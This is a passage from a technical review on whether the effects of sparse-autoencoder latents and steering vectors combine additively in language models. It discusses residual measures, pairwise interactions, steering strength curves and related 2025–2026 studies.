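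With more latents, the discrepancy can be much larger. Suppose each of 16 latents has an effect of 1 on its own, and every pair adds another 0.1. All 16 together then have an effect of 28, while their separate effects sum to 16. If a researcher removes each latent in turn while keeping the other 15, the response drops by 2.5 each time, and the drops sum to 40. Yet $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is only 0.6%. This is an extreme case, since real interactions probably have mixed signs and partly cancel.

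A small $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ therefore means that some sum predicts the responses well. This is a weaker condition than additive effects as defined at the start, but it is still useful for choosing between subsets. Ma and colleagues proved that the residual also limits how badly the best sum can misorder subsets, if misordering two subsets counts for more when their responses are further apart.

### Results when latents are removed

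The researchers measured 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, and the median residual was above zero in all of them. This was to be expected, since transformers aren't affine and the estimate can't be negative. (As a check, they also used a linear function of the activation as the response, and its residual was zero apart from rounding.)

The size of the residual is more informative. The main comparison covered six behaviours, including copying a name, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a fact. The median residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 for one fairly late layer in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. At these medians, a sum of single effects explained 92% to 98.5% of the variance in the responses, which were logits or logit differences.

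Earlier layers had larger residuals in most cases:

| Model | Behaviour | Earliest layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Copying a name | 0.298 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B | Copying a name | 0.177 | 0.020 |
| Mistral-7B | Recalling a fact | 0.266 | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Recalling a fact | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Copying a name | 0.200 | 0.256 |

We would expect a decline because fewer non-affine operations remain between a late layer and the output. This doesn't explain the last row, which is an exception.

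The residual also depends on how much of the activation the test removes. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ fell in eight of nine settings. For a smooth response, halving the contributions roughly halves the single effects but quarters the interactions between pairs, so the residual should fall to about a quarter. In a smaller Gemma model, raising the number of latents from 6 to 20 increased the residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. An SAE often has many more than 20 active latents, so the residual for its whole code might be larger.

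The exact values are uncertain. New samples of subsets for the same prompt typically changed the estimate of $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ by about 14%.

### Are the SAE's latents better units than other vectors?

Low residuals could be due to the network rather than the features, because if the network's response were nearly affine, the effects of any vectors would nearly add up. To check, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them. These rotated vectors had the same span and the same sum as the contributions. If each vector is kept with probability ½, the activations in the two tests also have the same mean and covariance, so a difference in the residuals can't be due to one test changing the activations more on average.

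The SAE's own contributions had the lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. On subject–verb agreement in Mistral, their median was 0.0218, compared with 0.1196 for the alternative. On number comparison in the same model, the two medians were almost equal, at 0.0646 and 0.0656.

This shows that additivity depends on the choice of vectors, but the SAE could have an advantage even if its latents don't match the network's features. Each latent is either kept or removed, so a curved response to its strength doesn't count as an interaction. After a rotation, the same curve can count as one. Suppose three contributions lie along the same direction, with sizes 3, 0 and 0, and the response is the square of their total. The response is 9 with the first contribution and 0 without it, and $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is zero. A rotation of the permitted kind changes the sizes to 2, 2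 and −1. The network and the total stay the same, but $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ rises to 0.23.

An SAE with a few strong latents and many weak ones could therefore do better than its rotations because its contributions are unequal in size. Comparing it with dictionaries whose contributions have a similar spread of sizes would be a harder test.

### What pairs of latents add

Ma and colleagues then added a term $\theta_{ij}$ to the response model for each of the 120 pairs. They compared the two versions by rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses on subsets not used for fitting. Average rank fidelity rose from 0.978 to 0.996, with an improvement in all 18 combinations. Using terms for 120 randomly chosen triples instead gave worse results in every combination, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement by themselves.

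Summing single effects already ranked subsets well. Pairs mattered more for picking the best subset. On average, the actual response of the subset with the highest prediction fell short of the true best by 2.7% of the range with single effects and by 0.5% with pairs.

These pair terms describe how the later layers respond to the activation, whereas PolySAE adds products to the reconstruction of the activation itself. The pair terms can be nonzero even when the activation is an exact sum of features. If the later layers were affine, there would be no pair terms, even if the activation contained products.

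Reconstruction error was a poor guide to whether effects added up. Across six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B, the researchers counted how often the fitted sum predicted the wrong direction for a change in the response. This frequency correlated at 0.27 to 0.43 with $\mathrm{SAR}_1$, but only −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error. Part of this difference arises because $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ and the direction errors are both calculated from the same fitted sum.

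### Adding directions instead of removing them

The same approach gave very different results for steering. The researchers took 16 SAE directions selected in earlier work to improve answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They steered Llama-3.1 8B with 1,024 combinations of these directions and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions.

| Model of the responses | Share of variance unexplained | Rank fidelity |
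|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Steering may have been less additive for at least two reasons. Removing a latent takes away part of an existing activation, whereas steering can produce activations that rarely occur in the model. The 16 directions also belonged to 16 different layers, from layer 12 to layer 30. Adding a vector at an early layer changes the activations to which later vectors are added, so the experiment included interactions that can't occur when all the vectors are added at one layer.

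The removal experiments also differed in measuring logits, which change continuously, instead of accuracy. An answer changes only when one option overtakes another, so a direction can have no effect on accuracy until a second direction brings the options close enough for the answer to change.

The results varied widely between subjects. Single effects left 0.22 of the variance unexplained for engineering questions and 0.92 for chemistry. Adding pairs made the predictions worse in five of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics, which is a risk when fitting a model with 137 parameters to 512 combinations. The overall figure of 0.64 is also uncertain, because single effects left 0.78 of the variance unexplained in a separate run with the same number of directions but fewer combinations.

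To find out which of these differences matters most, a researcher could add and remove the same latents at the same layer and measure the same logit.

### Steering towards several goals at once

Most studies of combined steering test whether the model reaches several goals at once. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues review earlier attempts in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026). In one, adding several vectors at the same layer mostly failed because they interfered with each other, while in another, a small experiment with two instructions succeeded with each vector at its own layer. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) draws the same contrast from earlier work.

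Kang and colleagues tested separate layers more systematically on four Llama and Qwen models. They computed each vector by subtracting the average activation for one kind of prompt from the average for another, then chose the layer and strength at which each vector worked best on its own. Changing the language of the answer worked best at earlier layers, and shortening the answer worked best at middle layers.

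When the researchers combined the two vectors, the results were generally worse than when they asked the model for a short answer in that language, and they varied more between languages. Another pair of vectors did better than prompting in all four models. The vectors in this pair were closer to perpendicular, which the researchers suggest may be a requirement for combining vectors.

With so few pairs, the evidence for that requirement is weak. Using perpendicular directions or separate layers also doesn't guarantee additive effects, as the normalisation example shows for the former and the MMLU-Pro experiment, where each of the 16 directions had its own layer, shows for the latter. Success at both goals doesn't show that the effects add up either. The score for language, for example, is the share of answers that a classifier assigns to the target language with over 95% confidence, so the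 joint effect could fall well short of the sum and still pass.

Steering can also have a joint effect that separate trials miss. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports suppressing three SAE latents together by subtracting the sum of their atoms. The model produced grammatical skeletons filled with placeholders in 7 of 72 completions, compared with none of 360 across five comparison conditions. The paper suggests that when only one latent is suppressed, the model takes content from the other two. If so, testing each latent separately would make all three look less important than they are. But seven completions are few, and the summed vector is almost twice as long as that of a single atom at the same strength.

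The measured effect of one atom can include the effects of several features. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), latents whose atoms have many close neighbours need less steering strength to change behaviour, because pushing the activation along one atom also moves it along the neighbours. Effects would still add up in an affine network despite this overlap.

A latent may also describe the input well without influencing the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes latents that match the text they activate on from latents that change the model's output in the expected way. The second kind were much better for steering. A latent could therefore match a true term of the activation but add almost nothing to the output.

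### How the output responds to larger changes

Adding the same vector twice is a simple test of additivity, because the effects add only if doubling the strength doubles the effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau analysed the role of strength in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). In their simplified language model, a steering vector changes every logit in proportion to its strength $\alpha$. The probability of token $t$ is then

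$$p_t(\alpha) = \frac{p_t(0)\,e^{\alpha M_t}}{\sum_u p_u(0)\,e^{\alpha M_u}},$$

where $M_t$ measures how strongly the vector favours the token. Suppose three tokens have starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and $M$ is 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength | Token with $M = 0$ | Token with $M = 1$ | Token with $M = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |

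The first two units of strength raise the probability of the middle token by 22 percentage points, and the next two lower it by about 18, even though the logits are exactly additive throughout.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of most tokens in their model rise and then fall in this way, while the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. They found the same rise and fall for tokens in real language models, and mostly S-shaped curves for concepts. In real transformers, normalisation stops even the logits from growing in proportion to the steering strength. At very large strengths, the output approaches a limit that depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt, so adding more of the vector has almost no effect.

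Whether effects add can therefore depend on how a researcher measures them. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues found this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), where they combined steering with examples in the prompt and tested whether Llama-3.1 8B answered yes-or-no questions as a particular persona would. In their model of the results, steering and examples each add to the log-odds of the persona, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence. For steering strengths not used to fit the model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's probabilities.

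If two changes each add 2 to log-odds of −4, either one alone raises the probability from 1.8% to 11.9%, and both together raise it to 50%. The joint effect is 48 percentage points, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. If the log-odds start at 0, the joint effect is again 48 points, but each separate effect is 38 points, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum. Bigelow and colleagues combined one steering vector with examples, so their experiments don't show that two steering vectors add in the same way.

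Rescaling the output can't fix every failure of additivity, because a rescaling that preserves order can't turn a rise followed by a fall into a straight line. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes three kinds of response to increasing steering strength. For two traits, the effect grew and then suddenly collapsed. For the tendency to use tools, moderate strengths made performance worse and higher ones led to a different stable behaviour. For the other two traits, steering only suppressed the usual behaviour.

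Other measurements look almost linear. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), straight lines explained at least 90% of the variance in how Llama-3.1 8B responded to steering along five moral dimensions. This doesn't rule out an S-shaped response, because a straight line explains about 97% of the variance of a logistic curve that runs from 2% to 98%, if the points are evenly spaced. A nearly linear response to one vector also doesn't show that the effects of different vectors add. If $y = h_1 + h_2 + h_1 h_2$ and the activation starts at zero, $y$ responds linearly to either entry alone, but raising both by 1 gives 3, while their separate effects add up to 2.

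Small changes can be misleading in the opposite way. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually moved the activation after a model's first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output hardly changed within a region but changed sharply at its boundary. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. Within a region, the effects of several small changes can seem to add up because all are close to zero. If the changes together cross a boundary, their joint effect can be large even though each change alone had almost no effect.
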